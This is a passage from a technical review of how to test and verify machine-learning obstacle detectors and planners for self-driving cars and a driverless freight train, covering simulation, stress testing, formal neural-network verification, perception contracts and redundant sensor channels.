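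Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it interacted with simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in natural traffic. This cut the number of tests by a factor of over 100,000, but they had simplified the traffic models because the full models would still have required around 10,000 laps. A reduction this large may not hold for realistic traffic.

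One version of the training produced the tarpaulin problem in practice. The network learned only from tests it had chosen itself, so it never found the crashes that its choices excluded, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose a hostile manoeuvre with 1% probability.

These experiments tested driving decisions, not obstacle detection. On the tracks, a computer sent the simulated vehicles' positions to the real car by radio, so the car did not have to find those vehicles in an image.

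The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, has the same limitation. They tested a newer version of Autoware, the open-source driving software used by Feng and colleagues, on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site. They estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. To check the traffic model, they ran it without the automated car and compared its rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles with Michigan's real rate of 3.00. They had no real data to check its traffic density, speeds or waiting times.

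Liu and colleagues bypassed the car's perception software and gave it the true position of every object. Even so, in a separate set of tests, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in none of 50 cases at a crosswalk. The test cases overrepresent difficult situations, so 79% is not how often the car would hit pedestrians in normal driving, but the collisions show that a perfect detector would not have made this car safe. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), limits the assessment to the decisions of a vehicle that otherwise works properly.

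The method is hard to extend to a detector because P(x) would have to include appearance. Feng and colleagues' vehicles had 33 possible manoeuvres at each step, and recorded driving showed how often drivers choose each one. Nobody has a comparable distribution for coats, shadows and dirt on the lens.

### Searching for failures

Some methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing trains a network to cause a collision, with a reward that favours likely disturbances. Optimisation-based search changes the scenario's parameters step by step to bring the vehicle closer to a collision.

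Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the researchers added random errors to the position that the truck perceived. They compared this with ordinary random sampling and with a diffusion model, a generative network that they trained to produce dangerous errors:

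| Method | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 9 |

The truck does not collide in 94.6% of cut-ins, but that figure measures how well the network learned to cause collisions. The network caused them with errors that are very unlikely under the assumed error distribution, and the collisions tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion model found more likely and more varied failures, although in four of its nine collisions the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Only the random sampling, which found no collisions, directly supports a statement about frequency. If the assumed error distribution is right, the truck collides in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins, with 95% confidence.

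That distribution is the main weakness when the method is used to verify a detector. Warner and colleagues treated it as an upper limit on the errors of a detector that meets its specification, but it describes only the size of position errors. It leaves out missed vehicles and treats errors at successive moments as independent, although a real detector's errors often persist.

Finding many failures also doesn't show that few remain. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failures. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reports that a search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software. These scenarios came from real crashes, so the figure doesn't show how often Apollo would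 crash in ordinary traffic.

*Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes an early example in which the search network learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception software and stopped the car. To estimate a failure rate from this result, testers would need to know how often such fog occurs and have evidence that simulated fog affects the detector as real fog does.

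### What the detector sees in a simulator

A simulated camera image is generated from 3D models of objects, surfaces and lights. A simulated lidar calculates where each laser pulse would hit, and better versions also model rain weakening the pulse and dark surfaces returning too little light to detect. Neither matches real data exactly, and detectors are sensitive to small differences.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, measured the effect on detectors of cars, buses and trucks. They took recorded drives from two urban districts in South Korea and rebuilt them in a simulator that already contained the districts' roads and buildings. They replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar 3D model in their library. A diffusion model then made the rendered images look more realistic. Three detectors trained on real images achieved these scores for mean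 average precision, out of 100:

| Detector | Real images | Simulator images | Simulator images made more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors kept only about half of their accuracy on the simulator's images and 59 to 69% on the more realistic ones. Some of this loss occurred because the simulated vehicles were misplaced, with the corners of their boxes on average 0.57 m from the real ones. The ranking also changed, with PETR clearly the best on real images but DETR3D the best on the more realistic simulated ones. A manufacturer that used this test to choose a detector would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

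Realistic appearance did not reliably predict how the detectors would respond. The diffusion model improved the images' score on a standard measure of realism from 101 to 13, where lower is better, but FCOS3D recovered only about a quarter of its lost accuracy. The images were much more useful for training. A version of FCOS3D trained only on them reached 90% of the accuracy of one trained on real images of the same scenes.

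### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Newer simulators build the scene from recordings instead of hand-made 3D models. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then render the street from positions the camera never occupied. *Cam2Sim* (2026) used this with a driving network that takes camera images as input. The network's behaviour matched real reference drives more closely than it did with standard rendering, though the evaluation covered only one urban scenario.

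*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) gives a more direct test for detectors. It reconstructs a scene from the front camera alone, renders the front-left camera's view, and compares a detector's output on the rendered image with its output on the real one. This comparison doesn't reveal people the detector misses in both images, so a test for missed obstacles also needs labels.

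*Apollo World* (2026), which reconstructs city blocks from several drives, acknowledges that such scenes can contain visual errors at new viewpoints and that inserted objects may not match their surroundings. The first problem is smaller for trains, because they stay on the recorded track and their viewpoint changes little. Inserted objects are a bigger problem, since almost every test needs an obstacle that was not in the recording. The detector may find an inserted person with unnaturally sharp edges more easily than a real one.

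Generative world models produce the sensor data themselves, including scenes that nobody recorded. They can make mistakes that ordinary rendering doesn't. Lim and colleagues describe how image generators can turn one kind of object into another when the input doesn't specify the object's appearance. If a generator turns a tarpaulin into a bush, the label is wrong, and so is the test result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues add in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that a learned simulator may match its recordings well and still be wrong once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. They recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

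### Validating a simulator for one use

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only three reported measurements of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even measuring all four does not show whether a difference in the images changes a test result. A visible difference may have no effect, while a small timing error can determine whether a vehicle stops in time.

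They therefore recommend validating a simulator for a particular decision. For the freight train, the decision might be whether the detector reports a standing person in daylight before the train is 900 m away. The tester stages encounters on a real track, reproduces each one in the simulator, and applies the same pass criterion to both. The pairs should include borderline cases, and the simulator's developers must not have used them for calibration. The tester also sets the acceptable amount of disagreement in advance. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

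| | Missed in simulator | Reported in simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 8 | 2 |
| Reported in reality | 4 | 186 |

The simulator's four false alarms waste engineers' time. The two encounters in which the detector passed in the simulator but failed in reality are more serious because they create false confidence. The overall miss rates are similar, at 6% in the simulator and 5% in reality, so comparing them alone would not reveal these disagreements.

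This table also limits how strict a claim the simulator can support. The real miss rate can be as high as the simulated miss rate plus the share of encounters that the detector misses only in reality. With two such encounters in 200 pairs, the 95% upper bound on this share is 3.1%. To bring this bound below 1.2 per million, the tester would need 2.5 million pairs with no such encounter, which takes as many real encounters as testing the detector directly. A simulator can reduce this number only if engineers can justify, without testing, that its errors occur only in certain conditions.

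For less strict claims, simulation can make real tests more informative. Sim2Val, one of the methods that Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss, uses control variates, a statistical technique that corrects the real result with the simulated one:

corrected rate = real rate in pairs + β × (simulated rate overall − simulated rate in pairs)

The factor β depends on how closely the two results agree, and is 0.66 for the table above. If the detector misses 4% of 20,000 simulated encounters, and the 200 pairs are a random sample of the same kinds of encounter, its 6% simulated miss rate in the pairs suggests that they were harder than average by chance. The corrected rate is 5% + 0.66 × (4% − 6%), or 3.7%, which is about as precise as a result from 400 real encounters. The correction roughly halves the number of real tests needed for the same precision, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold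 speed-up for driving decisions.

Official guidance also limits reliance on simulation results alone. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any conclusion beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, requires physical tests as well as virtual ones. It allows idealised perception in the virtual tests, so a good result in them is no evidence about the detector.

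### When repeated runs disagree

Running the same simulated test twice can give different results. The traffic may depend on random numbers, and the simulator, the detector and the planner often run as separate programs that exchange data at slightly different times in each run. The tester can use the same random numbers every time and make each program wait for the others, but the waiting hides late and dropped frames, as it does with replayed recordings.

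Liu and colleagues ran each test case three times and counted it as failed if the car crashed in any run. A case with a 30% chance of a crash in each run would fail 66% of the time and still pass 34% of the time. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether a car passes, but it would overstate the failure rate. To estimate that rate, the tester should average over all runs.

Repeating runs reduces random variation, but every run shares the simulator's modelling errors. A second simulator helps only if it makes different errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that two simulators can produce matching results that still differ from reality.

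### Claims that need no matching real test

Simulation can reveal faults in the planning software without realistic images. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after planning a new path around an entering car. The developers fixed the fault after it was reported. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software that predicts other vehicles' paths ignored traffic lights. The software's manual already listed this limitation.

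Simulation can also help set the detector's requirements. Engineers can delete a person from the simulated detections for one, two or three seconds to find the longest gap that still lets the train stop. The result depends on the tracker and the brakes, which engineers can check separately, and the detector doesn't need to process a rendered image.

When the detector misses an obstacle in a rendered image, the rendering itself may have caused the miss. If the detector overlooks a simulated person lying in low sun, the next step is to put a dummy on a real track at the same time of day.

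## Proving properties of the network

A run on a real track or in a simulator tests the detector on one sequence of images, while formal verification can cover infinitely many images at once. A verification tool takes the network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. For example, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photograph of a person by at most 1% of full brightness in each pixel, and an output might be acceptable if the confidence score for the person is above 0.5.

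The tool either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the set whose output is unacceptable) or runs out of time. A sound tool never reports a proof of a false claim. A complete tool will find a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, but the time needed may be impractically long.

### Bounding the output

Suppose a tiny network computes a confidence score

s = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

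where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks apply this function after each weighted sum. If x can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, both terms are positive and s is always 0.2. The tool has to prove that s stays above a threshold of 0.05.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each term separately and then combines the ranges:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.2) | Bounds on s |
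|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Over the whole range of x, the lower bound on s is 0.0, which is too low to prove that s always exceeds 0.05. That bound uses x = 0.5 in one term and x = 0.7 in the other, although x has the same value in both. Splitting the range in two reduces this error and raises the lower bound to 0.1 in each half, which completes the proof.

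Linear relaxation avoids most of this error by keeping track of how each term depends on x. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it gives x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2 without any splitting. It has to approximate only where the input of a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, x − 0.2 can have either sign, and the tool replaces the bent curve with a straight line above it:

ReLU(x − 0.2) ≤ 0.5x − 0.05

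It follows that s ≥ 0.5x + 0.05, which is at least 0.1. Interval bounds would again give 0.0.

When linear bounds are still too loose, the tool uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into cases, sets aside those it can prove, and splits the others again. Splitting the range of x works when there is one input, but a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 inputs. For images, tools therefore usually split on neurons. The input of one ReLU is negative in one case and positive in the other, so the ReLU is exactly a straight line in each. Thirty neurons whose inputs could have either sign can produce over a billion cases, so the running time depends on how many cases the bounds eliminate early.

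### What changes for an object detector

Even a simplified YOLO network with a 13 by 13 grid and five boxes per cell produces 845 boxes, and a verification tool has to work out which of them could be the network's final output. If one box's score can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8, either could score higher. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) keeps every box that could have the highest score and requires all of them to have the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap with the true box.

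Bounding the overlap involves the same difficulty as the tiny network. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 pixels, and each edge of the predicted box can lie up to one pixel from the true edge. The predicted box then covers between 64 and 144 square pixels, and shares between 64 and 100 of them with the true box. Interval arithmetic takes the combined area to be at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, divides the smallest shared area by this, and gets 0.36, which is below the usual requirement of 0.5. But a predicted box that shares only 64 square pixels with the true one must be 8 by 8 pixels and lie inside it, so the combined area is 100 and the overlap is 0.64, which is the true minimum.

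Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, showed how to calculate this minimum exactly from the extreme positions of the edges. On runway images with slight noise, the exact calculation raised the share of proved cases from 25% to 97%. The calculation is harder for SSD and YOLO networks because they output adjustments to preset boxes instead of corner positions. For these networks, Brückner and colleagues reduced it to checking at most 169 candidate boxes.

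Non-maximum suppression is even harder to verify, because whether it keeps a box depends on the scores and positions of the others. Brückner and colleagues avoid the problem by using images with a single object and taking the highest-scoring box as the output, so their proofs do not cover images of two people standing close together.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes non-maximum suppression and addresses objects that disappear from the output. The method estimates the range of the network's outputs under random changes to the image, then formally verifies the suppression step within that range. It works on practical YOLO models, but its guarantee is probabilistic, and Brückner and colleagues object that it issues unsound certificates even for small models. A safety argument for a requirement of about one miss in a million would have to include the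 probability that a certificate is wrong.

### Results on runway images

Cohen and colleagues used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. Their six-layer network always outputs the four coordinates of a box, with no confidence score, so the proofs cover badly placed boxes but not missed runways. With linear bounds, they proved an overlap of at least 0.5 for 97% of cases at a noise level of 0.0004, 75% at 0.0006 and 28% at 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. With interval bounds throughout the network, they could not prove this overlap for any case at any noise level.

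The paper also combines its results with published ones for a second network, which finds the runway's corners within the box. The box network tolerated noise of 0.0002 in all cases, but the corner network tolerated only 0.00000001, so a proof for the whole chain can be no stronger than the proof for the corner network.

Brückner and colleagues worked with larger networks: an SSD detector with 11.3 million weights and a YOLOv3-tiny detector with 8.7 million. For each test they took 50 runway images that the detector had handled correctly. These are some of the results at 128 by 128 pixels:

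| Detector | Largest change | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness, 0.01 | 48 | 2 | 0 | 29 s |
| SSD | Brightness, 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 731 s |
| SSD | Brightness, 0.5 | 0 | 47 | 3 | 222 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Brightness, 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 191 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Brightness, 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 593 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Contrast, 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 429 s |
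| YOLOv3-tiny | Motion blur, 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 153 s |

These changes are large compared with those in the 2024 study. The counterexamples are useful in themselves, and in one the overlap fell from 0.89 to 0.11. But the sample left out every image that the detector had originally got wrong, so 48 proofs in 50 do not mean that it is 96% reliable.

The running time also limits the method. At 731 seconds per image, checking one hour of video at ten frames a second would take about 300 days on the same computer, which had a fast graphics card. The low resolution is another limit, because the small aircraft that AirTrack detected would be less than one pixel wide in an image of this size. Brückner and colleagues also replaced one type of layer with a simpler one to make the proofs feasible, and they consider newer YOLO versions still very challenging for current tools.

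Developers can also train the network to be easy to verify. *LipSSD* (2026) reports that Nirala and Sarkar did this for a modified YOLOv2 runway detector, using the interval bounds that had proved nothing for Cohen and colleagues' ordinary network. The paper still describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets. A statistical alternative, randomized smoothing, combines the detector's outputs on many noisy copies of an image. One version needs 2,000 runs of the network for each detection, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

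### The VNN-COMP competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification tools on the same problems and on computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the top four of 13 tools in the main track:

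| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. Most of the problems do not involve object detectors, so the totals are weak evidence of how well the tools can verify obstacle detection.

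The 2025 competition had three sets of detector problems, all outside the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is close to the question of missed obstacles. Tools check whether the network still reports the same object in at least one box, with a high enough score, after any small change to the image. The network is a simplified YOLOv2 for images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 cases. A tool called NNV reported 71 proofs, but it can fall back on a statistical method. On a set of image-classification problems, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's 190 reported proofs as wrong after allowing for tiny rounding differences.

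The second set used a small YOLO network with only two varying inputs. Two tools solved all 39 problems, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. The third set, from Collins Aerospace, had 1.2 million inputs, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Two tools found counterexamples to all six problems, so there were no proofs at that size.

Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. The 2026 competition included classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels wide. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each pixel, classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% of them stable. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, classified only 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 35% stable. A detector trained to tolerate larger changes might similarly miss more obstacles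 in ordinary images.

### Errors in the proofs

Verification tools can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 problems in which the designers had hidden a counterexample, so any reported proof had to be wrong. On these problems, the tool CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12. An applicant who relies on a proof should run a second tool or, better, obtain a proof that an independent program can check. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

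Rounding causes a different problem, because many tools analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, while the vehicle's computer rounds after every operation. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another. The 2026 rules specify the software that checks each counterexample. This makes the competition's results repeatable, but the network can still give a different answer in borderline cases on a vehicle that runs different software.

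A safety margin helps account for rounding. If the detector's threshold is 0.50 and rounding always changes the score by less than 0.01, the tool can try to prove that the score stays above 0.51 before rounding, which would keep the rounded score above the threshold. Developers who convert the network to a faster format before installing it also need to verify the converted version, since the conversion can change the outputs.

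### A small set around one image

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover the wrong images. A railway wants to know that the detector finds all pedestrians in rain, but nobody can define that set of images because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The tool instead proves a property of slight variations of one recorded image. Durand and colleagues gave this limitation as a reason to estimate their runway detector's failure rate statistically. They noted that pixel noise can represent sensor errors but not changes in brightness or scale.

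An operator that has recorded 299 independent encounters and proves the detector stable around every one still has only 299 encounters. The proofs replace many tests on altered copies of those images, but they add no new pedestrians or kinds of obstacle. They can still rule out sensor noise as the sole cause of flicker in a recorded scene. If a proof covers all the noise that the camera can produce, noise alone cannot make the detector lose the person in that scene.

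Proofs can cover far more when a network's inputs are physical quantities instead of pixels. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft. A tool can check a requirement over ranges of these inputs. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. They proved the requirement in 139 and found a counterexample in 47, taking no more than about two minutes per problem. But these networks receive the other aircraft's position as an input, so the proofs assume that something else has already detected that aircraft.

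### Describing realistic changes

One reply to the objection is to replace pixel noise with changes that real cameras undergo, as Brückner and colleagues did. A brightness change alters all pixels together and has only one parameter, so a proof can cover a much larger change. But the proof assumes that the formula for the change matches the real effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 1.0 to every pixel would turn a real image white, yet the tool proved 12 of 50 images stable for brightness changes up to that size. This suggests that the formula leaves out saturation, which occurs when low sun blinds a camera. A uniform change also does not describe a shadow across half the track.

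Camera movement is harder to cover. The competition's MetaRoom problems use detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in five. But a typical case covered only 0.01 mm of movement in either direction, so covering one metre of a train's approach would take 50,000 adjoining proofs. The proofs also assume that the scan is accurate and that nothing else in the scene moves.

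### Images from a generative model

A generative network can describe a wider set of images with few inputs. In one set of competition problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. A verification tool treats the two networks as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

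With only five inputs, splitting their ranges becomes practical again, because halving each range once gives 32 cases. But the result depends on the generator. A counterexample may mean that the estimate is wrong or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance. More seriously, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never learned to draw an overturned trailer, the proof does not apply to one. Someone would have to validate the generator against real recordings, which raises the same difficulties as validating a simulator. The images in this set were also at most 64 by 64 pixels.

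### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how large the detector's errors may be, without describing images. Engineers then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors remain within that limit.

The car in the timing example travels at 20 m/s, records a frame every 2 m, needs 150 ms to process it and stops in 28.6 m. Suppose it brakes as soon as the detector places an obstacle the tracker has already confirmed within 40 m. If the detector overestimates distances by up to e metres, the obstacle may be as close as 40 − e metres before a frame can trigger braking. The car can travel another 2 m before the next frame and 3 m during processing. This leaves at least 35 − e metres, so the car stops in time if e is at most 6.4.

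The contract therefore requires the detector to report the obstacle in every frame within 40 m and to overestimate its distance by at most 6.4 m. If the contract allows one missed frame, the car travels 2 m further and the permitted error falls to 4.4 m. The proof uses only the car's motion and the braking rule, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes how researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. These proofs depend on the real network keeping the contract, which researchers check only on recorded inputs and outputs because the network's output depends on the surroundings in ways too complex to analyse. The paper also uses a contract while the vehicle is moving. Its method works out which true positions are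 compatible with the sensor readings and acts on the riskiest one. In the paper's example, a measured distance of 45 m could mean a true distance of 38.6 m, so the car would brake immediately.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed limit with probability ranges for the errors, then checks whether these ranges fit the place where the vehicle will operate. This is more realistic for a detector that sometimes misses an obstacle completely. Either kind of contract specifies exactly which errors to count, but does not change the number of independent encounters needed to show that they are rare.

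### Why neuron coverage proves nothing

Neuron coverage also uses the network's internal values, but it only measures which neurons a set of tests has activated. Suppose x in the tiny network can now be anywhere between 0 and 0.7. The single test x = 0.6 activates both neurons and gives s = 0.2, so coverage is 100% and the test passes. But the network fails at x = 0.03, where s = 0.03 is below the threshold, and a verification tool would find this failure.

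Tests that satisfy finer coverage measures can still miss failures. DeepGauge, a family of coverage measures, divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach. With ten sections, a test at x = 0.06 reaches the lowest section of the first neuron and passes, so a test set can reach every section without showing that the network fails for x below 0.05.

Most of the evidence suggests that coverage is a poor guide to how many faults a test set will find. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that different test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One measure showed no significant correlation with faults on any dataset or network. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*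 (2023) found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that earlier coverage measures fail because they treat each neuron separately and reduce its output to "active" or "inactive". It proposes a measure based on the joint outputs of a whole layer, and reports that this measure correlates with how varied a test set is and how well it reveals faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews the measure. If the correlation holds for obstacle detectors, testers could use the measure to choose which recordings to label first, but a coverage score would still not establish an upper limit on the miss rate.

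## Redundant channels and how much testing they save

No practical test or proof has shown that a single camera channel meets the freight train's limit of 1.2 misses per million demands. Two redundant channels could meet the limit together without either meeting it alone. If the train stops when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels do. If their misses are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 will both miss the same one only once in a million.

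Each channel then needs only a modest test. In this table, the tester splits the 5% error probability among the channels, so the result for the whole train still has 95% confidence:

| Channels | Permitted miss rate for each | Demands that each must handle without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 in a million | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 1.1 in 100 | 380 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 44 |

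Redundant channels would save as much testing for cars. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that showing directly that a car is safer than human drivers in Germany would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, and three would reduce it to 1.5 million, provided the channels fail independently.

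### Three subsystems for a car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, used the argument to make a very strict target testable. Their target was at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. They calculated that checking this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year, at 300 hours per car, or about a billion hours in total. The zero-failure rule requires three billion.

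They proposed three subsystems based on different technologies, with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. They counted both misses and "ghosts", meaning false alarms, which are dangerous if the car brakes hard at speed with another close behind. They did not assume full independence, only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for each kind of mistake, then

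probability of a dangerous mistake ≤ 6 × c × p²

With c = 1 and a target of one in a billion, p can be as high as 1.3 in 100,000 per hour. The zero-failure rule then requires about 230,000 hours for each subsystem, which 775 cars could record in a year. This agrees with the paper's figure of "order of 10⁵ examples" if an example is an hour of driving.

The saving in testing depends on c. With c = 100, each subsystem needs 2.3 million hours. If two subsystems always fail together, c equals 1/p and the saving disappears. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue on physical grounds that c is small. Bad weather impairs cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. They note that fog and heavy snow affect both cameras and lidars, but expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report nonexistent ones. The argument is plausible as a general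 tendency, but it does not give a value for c.

### Six channels for a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues applied the same idea to the driverless freight train, using cameras alone. Their analysis has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could make a module with two channels report a clear track when an obstacle is present.
2. Estimate each channel's miss rate with statistical tests based on the coupon collector's problem.
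3. Test whether the two channels' misses are independent.
4. Combine the miss rates in a probabilistic model of the module, which also covers faults in sensors, communication and voting.
5. Combine three such modules and calculate the hazard rate of the whole system.

In each of the three modules, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The two channels have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if they report different distances, it uses the shorter one. The three modules use differently trained networks and different image-processing software. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so an obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

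With a miss rate of 4% per channel, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of obstacles. Multiplied by two demands in 24 hours, this gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour. The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the correct value. The slip does not affect the conclusion. The corrected rate is still below the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that they use when applying a railway rule on triple faults, and the final step starts from the 0.16%:

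2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This hazard rate is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues found that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result, so the model reduces to multiplying 0.04 by itself six times.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tried redundant channels decades ago under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run together, and a voter takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. According to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, each version then went through a million automated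 tests.

Each version was very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* states that these critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independence, but it cannot show how strongly versions depend on each other in general, because it covered only one programming problem.

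Redundancy had worked well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this reasoning does not apply to design faults. Two copies of a faulty program fail on the same input, and separately written programs can contain related mistakes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that such programs fail independently when the failure rates are extremely low, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

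### Scenes that are hard for every channel

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone who writes the program. If p is the average failure rate, then

probability that two versions both fail = p² + variance of the failure rate between inputs

The versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

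For the freight train, suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles in 95% of scenes and 61% in the other 5%, perhaps because the sun is low. The average is still 4%. Within each kind of scene, the channels miss independently:

| Channels | All miss, if every scene is equally hard | All miss, with 5% hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 1.9% |
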